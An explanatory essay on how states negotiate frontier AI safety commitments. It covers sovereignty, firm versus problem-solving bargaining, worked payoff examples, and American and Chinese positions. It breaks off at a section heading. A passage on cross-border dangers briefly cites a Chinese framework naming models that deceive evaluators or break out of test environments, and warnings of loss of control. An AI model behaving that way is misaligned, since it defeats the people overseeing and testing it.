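# How states negotiate over frontier AI safety commitments

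## What is negotiated, and how strategies are told apart

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model at the frontier one year falls behind it the next, so talks that begin with one generation of systems in mind can easily end with another in use. Since 2023, governments have negotiated safety commitments for these models at summits, in the United Nations, in treaty talks and in direct meetings between the United States and China. A safety commitment is a promise by a state, or by companies at a state's invitation, about testing, reporting, securing or limiting frontier AI.

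People disagree about how states should conduct these talks. Some want a state to stand firm wherever a deal touches its sovereignty. Others would start from shared problems and look for terms that serve both sides. A third group would have states take parallel steps on their own, or build small coalitions, rather than wait for a general agreement. Nobody can judge between these approaches without knowing what states are negotiating over, what a state gives up by agreeing, and how an outsider can tell one way of negotiating from another.

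### Why governments discuss it together

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals for international agreements that had appeared since 2023 and collects the reasons given in them for acting across borders. AI hardware comes from a global supply chain, so checking whether a country keeps its commitments will probably require other countries' help. Harm from AI can also cross borders. And competing governments may neglect safety for fear of falling behind, a pressure that an agreement could relieve for all of them. The harms include cyber attacks, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons built with a model's help, and malfunctions, up to people losing control of a system. Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is and how soon it could happen.

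*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) quotes the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which governments called many AI risks "inherently international in nature", and then uses the history of other strategic technologies to explain why rivals might help each other. Rivals have cooperated against dangers that neither could manage alone, to make each other's conduct more predictable, and to share costs. Sometimes the leading state benefits when its rival is safer. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that block an unauthorised nuclear detonation. This worked because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information.

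It is much less clear that AI safety techniques pass the same test, because some of them make models perform better as well as more safely. Bucknall and colleagues' example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A government that shares such a technique may also help the recipient build more capable models.

### Kinds of commitment

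The commitments under discussion vary in how much authority, secrecy or freedom of action a state must give up, from almost none to a great deal.

A declaration is the least demanding kind of commitment. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, for example, ministers from 27 nations and the European Union reaffirmed a shared intent to guide AI and harness its benefits for good. Bucknall and colleagues class it as coordination, in which parties acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals separately. Signatories don't have to act jointly or open themselves to inspection.

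In a company pledge made at a summit, a government invites developers to promise certain practices, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release. The companies carry most of the burden, but the state carries a little too, because foreign governments can then hold its industry to the pledge.

An incident channel is an agreed line through which governments warn each other of serious AI incidents. The state itself has to act, and it gives up secrecy when it does, because a rival learns from the warning that something went wrong, and perhaps what and where.

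Shared testing requires closer technical cooperation. The American and British AI safety institutes (government bodies that study and test advanced models) ran a joint testing exercise in which they worked towards one goal, which Bucknall and colleagues call collaboration. This is manageable between allies, but they see several dangers between rivals: joint work could advance dangerous capabilities generally, help the weaker side catch up, expose national secrets (tests for biological or nuclear capabilities involve closely guarded information), or let someone plant a backdoor in shared infrastructure. The benefit is also uncertain because evaluation is an immature science, as Scholefield and colleagues stress, and a good result cannot certify a model as safe.

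A binding treaty adds legal obligation. How much this burdens a state depends on the treaty's clauses, especially the carve-outs, which exempt activities or actors, such as national security work or private firms. A treaty with generous carve-outs may require less of a state than reporting incidents candidly through an incident channel would.

Limits backed by inspection are among the most demanding commitments. Most such proposals set a threshold in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Scholefield and colleagues favour a treaty that would require audits of models, information security and the developer's governance for development above a threshold. An international network of safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The thresholds in the proposals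 they reviewed span a ten-thousandfold range, from 10^21 FLOP, proposed by the researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10^25, proposed by the campaign group PauseAI. The EU's AI Act already uses 10^25 to identify models with "systemic risk", so most of the international proposals would cover far more models than existing law does. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty has further tiers, under which models above 10^23 would go to a joint international laboratory and nobody could build one above 2.5 × 10^25.

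Compute thresholds have to be updated because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Miotti and Wasil therefore propose that the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. A state that signs would be accepting a limit that its rivals will help to reset, which is a larger concession than accepting the original figure.

The order of the list is a judgement, and individual cases don't always fit it. It ranks commitments only by what a state gives up to make them, not by their depth, meaning how far they change what the state would otherwise do. For example, a government can sign a binding treaty that requires only what it already does.

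States negotiate AI safety commitments in many forums. The UK, South Korea and France hosted the first AI summits. The United Nations had a High-Level Advisory Body on AI, and its agency UNESCO has a recommendation on AI ethics. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a set of AI principles; the G7 has the Hiroshima process; and the Council of Europe has a framework convention. The safety institutes also work directly with each other, and the US and Chinese governments sometimes do too.

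### Sovereignty and what it costs

Negotiators often invoke sovereignty but do not always mean the same thing by it. *Rethinking the sovereign state model* (Krasner, 2001) distinguishes four meanings.

- International legal sovereignty is recognition. Other states accept a territory as independent and able to make agreements.
- Vattelian sovereignty, after the eighteenth-century jurist Emmerich de Vattel, is non-interference. No outside authority operates within the state. (Krasner and others used to call this Westphalian sovereignty, and many people still do.)
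- Domestic sovereignty is the structure of authority inside the state, together with the control that officials really exercise there.
- Interdependence sovereignty is control over what crosses the border, including goods, capital, people and ideas.

A state can have some of these kinds of sovereignty without the others. Somalia in the late 1990s had lost control of its territory, but it could still have non-interference as long as no outsider tried to shape its institutions. Eastern European states had full international recognition during the Cold War, even though the Soviet Union interfered in their domestic institutions. Members of the European Union used their legal sovereignty, the power to sign treaties, to set up courts and monetary authorities above themselves.

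Hardly anyone disputes recognition in talks on frontier AI. States guard non-interference, because admitting inspectors and foreign auditors or letting outsiders pause a training run would give someone else authority inside the country. Frontier AI also weakens control of borders, even for states that sign nothing. Krasner reported in 2001 the common complaint that governments could not control knowledge because of the internet, and a model that anyone can download makes that problem more acute. So a government may reject an agreement and avoid outside interference, but still lose control of what enters the country.

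If signing a treaty is itself an exercise of sovereignty, as the EU example suggests, then signing one that a state is free to refuse cannot literally violate its sovereignty. A state that raises this objection is claiming that the treaty would require it to give up too much for what it would get in return.

Krasner also sorts the ways rulers compromise autonomy by whether anyone ends up worse off and whether each side's conduct depends on the other's. Conventions, such as human rights accords, leave nobody worse off and bind each ruler whatever the others do. Contracts also leave nobody worse off, but each side performs only if the other does. Coercion works through credible threats and leaves the target worse off, while imposition falls on a state too weak to resist. A summit declaration on AI looks most like a convention. Anything that would restrain the leading powers looks like a contract,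 in which, for example, each state opens its laboratories only if the other does. A contract needs some means of checking performance, and that checking further intrudes on each state's autonomy.

In the study of international law, sovereignty cost is the authority, secrecy or freedom of action that a state gives up by accepting a commitment. It rises as the obligation becomes more binding, as the wording becomes more precise, and as an outside body gains more power to interpret or enforce it. Softer terms are therefore easier to agree on, and governments often prefer them. An issue is sovereignty-linked when agreement would let outsiders influence or observe what a state regards as its own to decide.

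Even intrusive monitoring can be designed to reveal what was agreed with less risk of revealing anything else. The Open Skies Treaty, one of Bucknall and colleagues' examples, lets members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. The observed country may inspect the aircraft beforehand to confirm that it carries only the agreed sensors, at agreed resolutions, or may supply its own aircraft for the flight.

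### Firm and problem-solving negotiation

The basic distinction, between distributive and integrative bargaining, comes from Walton and McKersie (1991, first published 1965), who drew on negotiations between American unions and employers. Distributive bargaining is competitive behaviour over the division of limited resources, while integrative bargaining, or problem-solving, increases the joint gain. Alongside both, each side tries to influence the other's attitudes, and the members of each side negotiate among themselves. This internal negotiation matters in AI because the diplomats at the table may answer to security agencies and an industry ministry that want different things.

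Hopmann (1995), in *Two Paradigms of Negotiation*, describes how theories of negotiation developed around the same two ideas, bargaining and problem-solving, and points out that each defines flexibility differently. In bargaining theory, a flexible party makes concessions at a good rate and offers new proposals, while in problem-solving theory it searches for a solution that satisfies the needs, identities and interests of everyone involved. A state can be flexible in the first sense but not the second if, for example, it steadily lowers an extreme opening demand without ever explaining what it needs.

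In AI talks, a firm position is narrower than distributive bargaining. A state holding one makes a demand or refusal, offers no concession on it and is willing to end up without a deal. A state that steadily lowers its demands is bargaining distributively, but it is not firm. In problem-solving, states exchange information about their needs and redesign the deal so that each side gains. Odell (2010), in *Three islands of knowledge about negotiation in international organizations*, insists that this requires no altruism and does not mean yielding without compensation. A state that just gives in is neither holding a firm position nor problem-solving.

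Odell also complains, fairly, that scholars use these words in incompatible ways. Some treat bargaining as another word for negotiation, some reserve it for competitive behaviour, and some contrast it with arguing. Neither "distributive" nor "integrative" fits a whole negotiation if one party stonewalls while the other looks for joint gains. He therefore proposes placing each party's conduct on a continuum from purely distributive to purely integrative before describing the negotiation as a whole. Lipsky, Seeber and Avgar (2015), in *From the Negotiating Arena to Conflict Management*, argue that Walton and McKersie had always meant a spectrum, and that later readers turned it into a choice between two types, one good and the other crude. For AI talks, the sensible unit of analysis is one state's conduct on one issue over one period, because the same government may flatly refuse inspection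 and be inventive about incident reports in the same week.

Under either strategy, each party has a reservation point, the worst deal it would still prefer to no deal. Much of the literature calls this the resistance point. eCampusOntario's *Negotiation*, a teaching text, explains it with a sale in which the seller asks for more than she expects, the buyer offers less than he would pay, and each tries to discover the other's limit. If the buyer's limit is above the seller's, the range between them is the zone of agreement. If it is below, no amount of skill will produce a deal on those terms.

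A party's alternative, meaning what it expects to happen without a deal, determines its reservation point. Odell considers perceived alternatives a better guide to behaviour and outcomes than a state's power or size. But in experiments, people who take one side's perspective overestimate how good their own alternative is and underestimate how compatible the other side's aims are with theirs. When both sides do this, the zone of agreement becomes smaller than the facts would allow. A government that says it can live without an AI agreement may therefore believe this sincerely and still be wrong.

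### Observable signs

A state's negotiating strategy leaves observable signs. The table draws on the tactics in Odell and Hopmann, and its last column gives the most common way to misread each sign.

| Sign | Firm | Problem-solving | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concessions | None on the issue in dispute | Trades, or new terms that both sides prefer | A state may "concede" what it never valued |
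| Reasons | Repeats the principle or the demand | Explains the need behind the demand and asks about the other side's | Talk of principle may be for voters at home |
| Information | Keeps its needs and limits to itself | Shares enough to find joint gains | Some secrets are real secrets |
| Issues | Keeps a demand in the package, or a topic off the agenda, whatever the effect on the rest | Adds an issue to make a trade, or drops one to save the rest | Dropping an issue may be just what a firm state wanted |
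| Leaving | Accepts no deal openly | Stays and redrafts | Threats can be bluff, and staying can be delay |

Whether negotiators discuss their reasons is the easiest of these signs to notice. O'Reilly's *Organizational Behavior*, a management textbook, contrasts a negotiator who announces "I can't go beyond this point on this issue" with one who asks why the issue matters so much to the other side. In AI talks, one delegation might declare inspection unacceptable, while another might ask which facts an inspector would need and whether someone could supply them another way.

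Changes in the agenda are the hardest to interpret. Issue linkage makes agreement on one subject depend on a concession on another. Odell notes that adding an issue this way can widen, shrink or destroy the zone of agreement. Scope narrowing, or dropping contested issues so that the rest can go through, is just as ambiguous. The parties may have redesigned the deal together, or one may have refused until the others gave up. The final text looks the same either way, so only the drafts and the sequence of offers can show which happened.

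The issue under negotiation also affects how the parties behave, whoever they are. Walton and McKersie found less problem-solving over strictly economic items, where one side's gain is the other's loss, than over rules about future rights and duties. Gilbert Winham later saw the same pattern in the Tokyo round of trade talks, where governments haggled over tariff rates but were more exploratory about new rules. A state that seems cooperative on incident reporting and stubborn on compute limits may therefore be following the same strategy on both, and behaving differently because the issues differ in kind.

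### The bias in the evidence

A government that refuses to sign does so publicly, often with a statement explaining why, and it refuses partly in order to make that statement. Problem-solving happens mostly in private, because a delegation that reveals what it really needs also reveals where it might concede.

Strategies are also hard to tell apart in diplomacy on other subjects. Hopmann reports that research generally finds bargaining more often than problem-solving in international negotiations. He attributes this partly to diplomats' training, since most learn a realist view of world politics and so expect a contest. But he adds that researchers' methods emphasise bargaining variables and that problem-solving is subtler and harder to detect. Some unknown part of the difference therefore comes from how negotiations are studied. Strategies are unlikely to be easier to identify in AI negotiations,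 because Bucknall and colleagues found that even the procedures states use to manage the risks of cooperating with a rival are opaque.

Counting positions in the public record will make states look firmer than they are. The record also distorts judgments about which strategies succeed. Quiet problem-solving looks more effective than it is because it leaves a visible result, an agreed text, only when it works. Public firmness looks less effective than it is because everyone can see a walkout, but outsiders rarely see the concessions made earlier to prevent one.

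Public statements are also a poor guide to what a state will privately accept. Krasner calls the habit of proclaiming one norm and acting on another "organised hypocrisy", and he thinks leaders who must appeal to several constituencies find it irresistible. In his earlier book on the subject, he argued that rulers are motivated more by the desire to stay in power than by abstract principle. A minister who tells parliament that no foreigner will ever see inside a national laboratory may mean it, or may already have a draft agreement that allows inspections.

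### A worked example

Numbers make the logic easier to see. These are invented.

Two states are discussing a channel through which each would warn the other of AI incidents above some threshold of severity. They would set the threshold midway between their preferences. Each state values this deal at 2 and having no deal at 0. One of them proposes adding mutual inspection of laboratories. After counting what each learns about the other, inspection would lower the first state's payoff by 3 and the second's by 4.

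With inspection included, the package is worth 2 − 3 = −1 to the first state and 2 − 4 = −2 to the second. Both values are below the states' reservation point of 0, so both refuse, and to an observer the two governments appear to be standing firm on sovereignty. Removing the inspection clause restores a zone of agreement, because each state then gains 2, without any change in either government's attitude.

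A side payment could not have made the package acceptable to both states. The two values sum to −3, and a transfer between the states would not change that sum, so at least one state's value would remain below zero. Linkage can work only if at least one state wants the extra item. If inspection had been worth 5 to the first state and still −4 to the second, the first could have offered a concession on another subject worth between 4 and 5, and both would have done better than with notice alone.

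Now suppose the two states have dropped inspection and are negotiating only the reporting threshold. The first wants to report almost everything, and the second only disasters. Each can insist on its own threshold or yield. If both yield, they settle on the midpoint, and if both insist, the talks fail. The first number in each cell is the first state's payoff.

| | Second state insists | Second state yields |
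|---|---|---|
| **First state insists** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **First state yields** | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

The midpoint is fair but not stable, because a state that is sure the other will yield does better to insist and take 3. There are two stable outcomes in which one state insists and the other yields, and each state prefers a different one. If nothing settles which state gets its way, the mixed equilibrium remains, in which each state insists with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between insisting and yielding. Let $p$ be the probability that the other side insists. Insisting then gives $3(1-p)$ on average, and yielding gives $p + 2(1-p) = 2 - p$. These are equal when $p = 1/2$.

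So each state insists half the time, and the talks fail one time in four, when both insist. Each state's expected payoff is $2 - 1/2 = 1.5$, compared with 2 at the midpoint. The two states' payoffs add up to 4 in every agreement, so insisting can only move value from one state to the other or, if both insist, lose it all. But a state whose partner reliably yields gets 3 by insisting.

The odds of failure depend on how bad each state thinks it would be to have no agreement. Suppose both governments come to believe that an unreported incident would be dangerous, and failure is now worth −1 to each. Insisting then brings $3 - 4p$, and it is worth the same as yielding at $p = 1/3$. Talks fail one time in nine, and each state expects about 1.67, which is more than before because failure has become worse. This fits Odell's hypothesis from trade talks that negotiators move towards integrative tactics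 when their outside option deteriorates, although yielding in this game is not yet problem-solving.

In problem-solving, the states would ask why their thresholds differ. Perhaps one state fears hearing too late, and the other fears revealing which laboratory had the accident. An early warning that leaves out the laboratory's name, with details shared only above a higher level of severity, might then be worth more than 2 to each state. The table doesn't include that option, and neither state would find it by choosing between insisting and yielding.

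## The case for standing firm on sovereignty

Asking a rival why it wants a different threshold helps only if the rival is willing to discuss thresholds. Officials in both Washington and Beijing have argued that a state should refuse to discuss some matters, because any concession reduces its right to decide for itself. They want to protect different things, but their arguments share several premises.

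### The American doctrine

US Vice President JD Vance made an early version of this case at the Paris summit in February 2025. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that his administration planned to keep the United States in the lead. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He argued that when a dominant company requests safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the company. He also said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening their rules for American technology firms, as reports suggested they might.

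Vance still left room for some kind of agreement, since he asked for international regimes that would help AI develop. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, left less room. According to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*, he told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies" to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In the United Nations transcript of that debate, he also calls social equity, climate catastrophism and "so-called existential risk" ideological fixations. American diplomats repeated the refusal a month later, telling a General Assembly committee in the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) that AI governance "must respect national sovereignty".

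By the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the administration was also offering an alternative. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, urged governments not to join international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". He used "real AI sovereignty" to mean that a country owns first-rate technology and uses it for its own citizens. He thought complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic for any country because the AI stack (the chips, data centres, models and applications that make up a working system) is too complex. He therefore argued that countries should adopt the best components now, which in his view are American, while their own companies develop theirs. He announced a scheme to integrate partner countries' companies into the American stack, new financing through US development and export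 agencies, and a Tech Prosperity Corps that would send technical volunteers abroad.

Kratsios is talking about what a country owns and can run, which is not sovereignty in any of Krasner's senses. Non-interference, for example, is about who has authority inside a country. A state could own excellent data centres and still depend on a foreign supplier for the next generation of chips. Kratsios promised that buyers would keep what American companies built for them ("They build it; it's yours"), and open models that customers can run themselves do reduce dependence. But he also praised Trump for repealing the previous administration's "diffusion framework", a set of export rules that had put India in a second tier. That example is awkward for him because American presidents, not India, decided both to restrict India's access and to restore it.

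The offer makes more sense as a negotiating move, because a country that can get chips, finance and engineers directly from Washington has less need of a UN process. Kratsios (2025), in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, had already told Pacific governments that he hoped AI would be a tool for bilateral diplomacy.

### The Chinese doctrine

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had earlier set out two principles, non-interference and equality, in its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Under the first, anyone supplying AI to another country should respect its sovereignty and obey its laws, and nobody should use AI to meddle in its internal affairs, social system or social order. Under the second, all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". China therefore opposes "exclusive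 groups" that obstruct other countries' development, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, a description that fits American controls on chip exports.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) keeps respect for national sovereignty among its principles and adds respect for "developmental differences". China wants the UN to be the main channel for digital governance. It is also willing to discuss safety. The plan proposes risk testing, information sharing and emergency response, and in 2023 Beijing supported UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI.

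China resists limits that would keep it behind the United States. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, called for slower AI development worldwide and continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesman accused him of "fearmongering", and that the state-run Global Times called his essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China". *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, from the Russian-language outlet The Insider, quotes an article in which China's minister of state security similarly complained that some countries use talk of national security to restrict other states' access to advanced technology. But Amodei spoke for a company, and Trump was playing down calls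 for a slowdown that same weekend, so Beijing might respond differently to an official American offer.

Each doctrine also requires other states to give up some sovereignty. The United States is controlling its own border when it decides which chips may leave the country, and China's claim to equal rights would require it to stop. European governments are exercising domestic authority when they regulate American companies on their territory, and Vance said the United States would not accept that. Other states cite sovereignty as a reason to support international agreements. According to the United Nations transcript of the September 2025 debate, Algeria's foreign minister argued that the UN convention against cybercrime could help states protect their sovereignty over data. For a country without frontier AI companies, international law may be the best protection available.

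### Who loses from a common limit

The American argument is that limits would hurt the leader most, because it is the state they would actually stop. The United States has much at stake. Kratsios said that America's four largest AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and that more than three quarters of the billion people using leading American AI platforms were abroad. Trump's version of the argument, in The Korea Times, was "whoever wins AI, wins". If he is right, no safety benefit could easily compensate the leader for coming second.

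But who loses depends on the kind of limit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leader's best model scores 100 on a capability scale, the rival's scores 80, and both gain 20 points a year, so the rival is one year behind. With a ceiling of 120, the leader has to stop after one year and the rival catches up a year later, which eliminates the lead. If both states instead halve their pace, the gap stays at 20 points, but the rival now needs two years to cover it, so the lead doubles when measured in time.

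Washington's objection therefore applies to ceilings, while Beijing's suspicion of containment applies better to slowdowns, especially if the state that is behind also can't buy the best chips. Amodei proposed both a slowdown and chip controls, so Chinese officials had some reason to read his essay as they did. Neither objection applies much to an incident channel, which requires a state to give up some secrecy but doesn't cap anyone's models.

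### Rivals who cheat

Vance told the Paris summit that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence and surveillance. In the October 2025 statement, the United States complained of "persistent non-compliance" with arms agreements by certain states. The Korea Times reports that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models, which means extracting their capabilities, typically by training another model on their answers. If a rival already takes other countries' technology, its promise to limit its own models is worth little, and a government that keeps its word would be restraining only itself.

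The risk that the other side will cheat is a good argument against promises that nobody can check, but a much weaker one against agreements with inspection, which a government protective of its sovereignty likes least. A state that refuses unverified promises for fear of cheating, and refuses inspection because it is intrusive, has ruled out every deal.

The US government is itself fairly optimistic about verification. In the same October statement, American diplomats predicted that AI would "increase confidence in arms control agreements". In his speech to the General Assembly a month earlier, Trump offered to develop an AI verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention. Refusing to sign any agreement also does not stop theft or distillation, which the US government says are already happening.

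### Vague promises that harden

A text can be symbolic when a state signs it and require sacrifices ten years later, a possibility that Kratsios's choice between symbolism and sacrifice leaves out. Diplomats quote the agreed phrase in the next declaration, officials write guidance on it, and campaigners ask why the government isn't living up to it. Objecting at the start is easier than objecting after signing five declarations, when a state has to explain its signatures as well as defend its objection.

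Events at the UN give this worry some support. In 2023 China was asking only for discussions about an institution. By September 2025 the General Assembly had created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and Panama's foreign minister was saying that an international regulatory framework was urgently needed, according to the UN transcript.

But Vance's own examples of burdensome foreign rules don't fit the argument. He complained about the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and the GDPR, its data protection law. The EU passed both on its own authority, and they apply to American companies because those companies serve users in Europe. Neither law grew out of a vague declaration signed by American negotiators, so refusing to sign one would not have prevented them. A government that fears a declaration will harden into binding rules can also ask for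 an expiry date, or for a clause requiring its consent to any stronger version. Either would harm its interests less than staying away and leaving others to write the text.

### Binding oneself

The boldest claim for firmness is that refusal changes what the other side will accept. Thomas Schelling explained how this could work in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to one buyer and $16,000 to anyone else, so the two sides could settle anywhere between those prices. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. At a price of $17,000 the house would now cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him, so the seller knows he will not pay it. Limiting his own choices gets the buyer a lower price, provided that the seller sees the bet and can't undo it.

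Governments can do something similar by taking public positions that would be humiliating to abandon. When Kratsios rejected global governance in New Delhi, he added that the administration had "now said many times" that it rejected it. Each repetition makes a reversal more embarrassing, which by Schelling's logic makes the refusal more believable.

Robert Putnam argues in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) that domestic politics can also strengthen a negotiator's position. He describes a negotiator as playing two games at once, one with foreign governments and one with the people at home who must ratify the result. He calls the set of agreements that could win ratification the win-set. A small win-set makes a deal less likely, but it can improve the terms for the negotiator, because he can truthfully say that his legislature would reject anything worse.

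Suppose one state's legislature would accept up to six laboratory inspections a year and the other state insists on at least two. They could agree on any number from two to six. If the legislature will accept no more than three, its resistance gets its state better terms, because the other state has to settle for two or three. If it will accept only one, the same resistance prevents any agreement.

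Schelling saw a danger in his own argument, that both sides may bind themselves to incompatible positions and then be unable to move. Washington has publicly committed itself against global governance, and Beijing against exclusive groups and containment. But a direct agreement between the two governments, outside the UN and without new restrictions on Chinese technology, would break neither commitment. The two had already discussed AI directly in Geneva in 2024. A deal that required UN inspectors would conflict with Washington's commitment, and one that required tighter chip controls would conflict with Beijing's.

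A refusal can also be a bluff. The American refusal is presidential policy rather than law, so a president can drop it, as Trump dropped the diffusion framework. The US Constitution does provide the domestic constraint that Putnam's argument requires, because a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. But Vance and Kratsios presented the refusal as the administration's own position, and a negotiator who is himself the main opponent of a deal can't easily claim that others are holding him back. Putnam thought that representatives of an entrenched dictatorship were less able to plead domestic pressure convincingly, and this applies to Chinese diplomats.

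There is little sign so far that refusal has changed anyone's position. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from an American free-market think tank, says the Paris speech "reset the global dialogue", but R Street published it on the day of the speech, before other governments had time to change anything. The organisers had already replaced "Safety" with "Action" in the summit's title. A year later, Kratsios welcomed the move from safety to action to impact but doubted that the changes were "much more than cosmetic". He was still complaining about the "atmosphere of fear" at the UN's Global Dialogue, so American opposition had not ended it or, in his view, improved it.

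Refusing a forum can also leave it to a rival. The administration's AI Action Plan lists countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies as a key policy action, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. An American delegation that won't negotiate in those bodies will find that hard to do. Meanwhile, China keeps recruiting partners. In July 2026, it used its annual AI conference to launch a plan for international cooperation in eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development, as the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports.

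### Waiting for better terms

Even two states that both want a deal may hold out for a long time. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), James Fearon argues that if a deal will last, its terms matter for longer, so each state has more reason to hold out for better ones. He models the bargaining as a war of attrition, in which both states go without the benefits of a deal until one gives in. Earlier theorists had generally expected cooperation to be easier when states care about a long future together, since cheating now would lose them later benefits. Fearon agrees that this helps states enforce a deal once they have settled its terms.

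A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect. Two states want a deal that will be useful for the next $T$ years, after which the technology will have made it obsolete. Each year the deal is worth 3 to the state that gets its preferred terms and 1 to the state that gives in. A state that gives in now receives $T$ in total. Alternatively, it can hold out for a year and then give in if its rival hasn't. If $q$ is the probability that the rival gives in during that year, holding out is worth

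$$(T-1)\,[3q + (1-q)] = (T-1)(1+2q).$$

The two choices are equally good when

$$q = \frac{1}{2(T-1)}.$$

With a two-year deal, holding out is worthwhile only if the rival is at least 50% likely to give in during the first year, but with an eleven-year deal, a 5% chance is enough.

This suggests standing firm on some AI questions and not others. A compute threshold that better algorithms will soon make obsolete isn't worth a long fight, but a veto in a permanent institution may be. Two of the usual arguments for firmness are also hard to combine under this model. A government that expects its rival to cheat within a year expects a short deal, with a small $T$. It may have good reason to reject that deal, but little reason to spend years improving the wording.

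The calculation also assumes that the rival will be as willing to accept the same terms later as it is now, which a leader can't rely on. The Korea Times describes Chinese models as often cheaper than advanced American ones and, by some measures, just as capable. If China continues to catch up, Washington may be offered worse terms in two years than it could get today, but if the American lead grows, waiting will have helped. The decision therefore depends on a forecast of that lead, and the experiments Odell describes suggest that negotiators tend to overrate their own alternatives. While they wait, both states also go without any protection the deal would have given them.

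### Refusing a forum, a text or a subject

A flat public "no" can mean several things, and the right response depends on which one a government intends.

A state can reject a forum's authority and still discuss the same problem elsewhere. Much of the American position looks like this. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms,’* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the administration still opposed working with international governing bodies on AI frameworks. But Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said that conversations with allies about responding jointly to certain national security threats were continuing. China also rejects some forums, but it objects to exclusive groups and prefers the UN.

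A state that refuses a text rejects its wording but stays in the talks. Vance's request in Paris for a friendlier international regime can be read this way, even though the United States did not sign that summit's declaration. China's complaint about containment may also be an objection to terms. A slowdown without chip controls would at least remove the reason Beijing has given for objecting, though Beijing might still reject it.

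Refusing to discuss a subject is the firmest form of objection, because changing the venue or wording will not overcome it. In a speech to the Security Council, Kratsios came close to this on existential risk, which he treated as an ideological fixation rather than a problem to manage. Yet he also warned in that speech, according to the United Nations transcript, that improper use of AI could "erode deterrence" and have destabilising effects. He seems willing to discuss some dangers as questions of national security but not as questions of global AI safety.

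On this reading, the American stance is firm on global governance but not on every safety issue. Officials repeated the refusal from September 2025 to June 2026, offered no alternative terms for a global body and openly preferred having none. Helberg's talks with allies are the main sign that the refusal does not extend to all safety issues. Another government could test this by offering a single proposal, such as early warning of a serious cyber incident, directly to Washington instead of through the UN. If American officials engaged with it, their objection would have been to the forum. If they refused again, asked for no changes and suggested no other venue, redrafting the proposal would probably be a waste of time.

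## The case for solving shared problems first

A government that refuses to discuss a subject under one name will sometimes discuss it under another, and people who favour solving shared problems first think this happens often enough to plan for. They would start with a danger that both sides want to avoid, work out a modest arrangement for dealing with it, and leave the contest over who leads in AI for later. Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

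This approach assumes that some AI risks harm every state, that states can share some safety work without giving away an advantage, and that successful small agreements make larger ones possible. The evidence is better for the first two assumptions than for the third.

### Dangers that cross borders

Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that people could misuse a model built in either country to cause a catastrophe anywhere. American models had already found software vulnerabilities that experts had missed for decades, and Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same. Trade also spreads the harm. An article in Tech Policy Press cites S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang's point that a cyberattack which shut down much of China's manufacturing would have effects around the world. Even an American government indifferent to China's welfare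 would therefore have a reason to prevent such an attack.

Chinese officials have not always accepted that the more exotic dangers of AI are real. At talks in Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic, according to participants who spoke to the Los Angeles Times. Two years later, a Chinese standards committee's safety framework named models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, according to *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* in The Indian Express. In November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The framework is only guidance, and the journal may have been giving its own view, but Chinese institutions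 now describe the problem in terms that American researchers would recognise.

Two states can agree that a danger exists and still want different responses to it. A government may fear AI-assisted attacks on its hospitals and also want to keep the ability to attack another country's. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. States have a much clearer shared interest in preventing accidents, and crimes by people neither government controls, than in limiting capabilities that both militaries want.

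### Technical work that rivals could share

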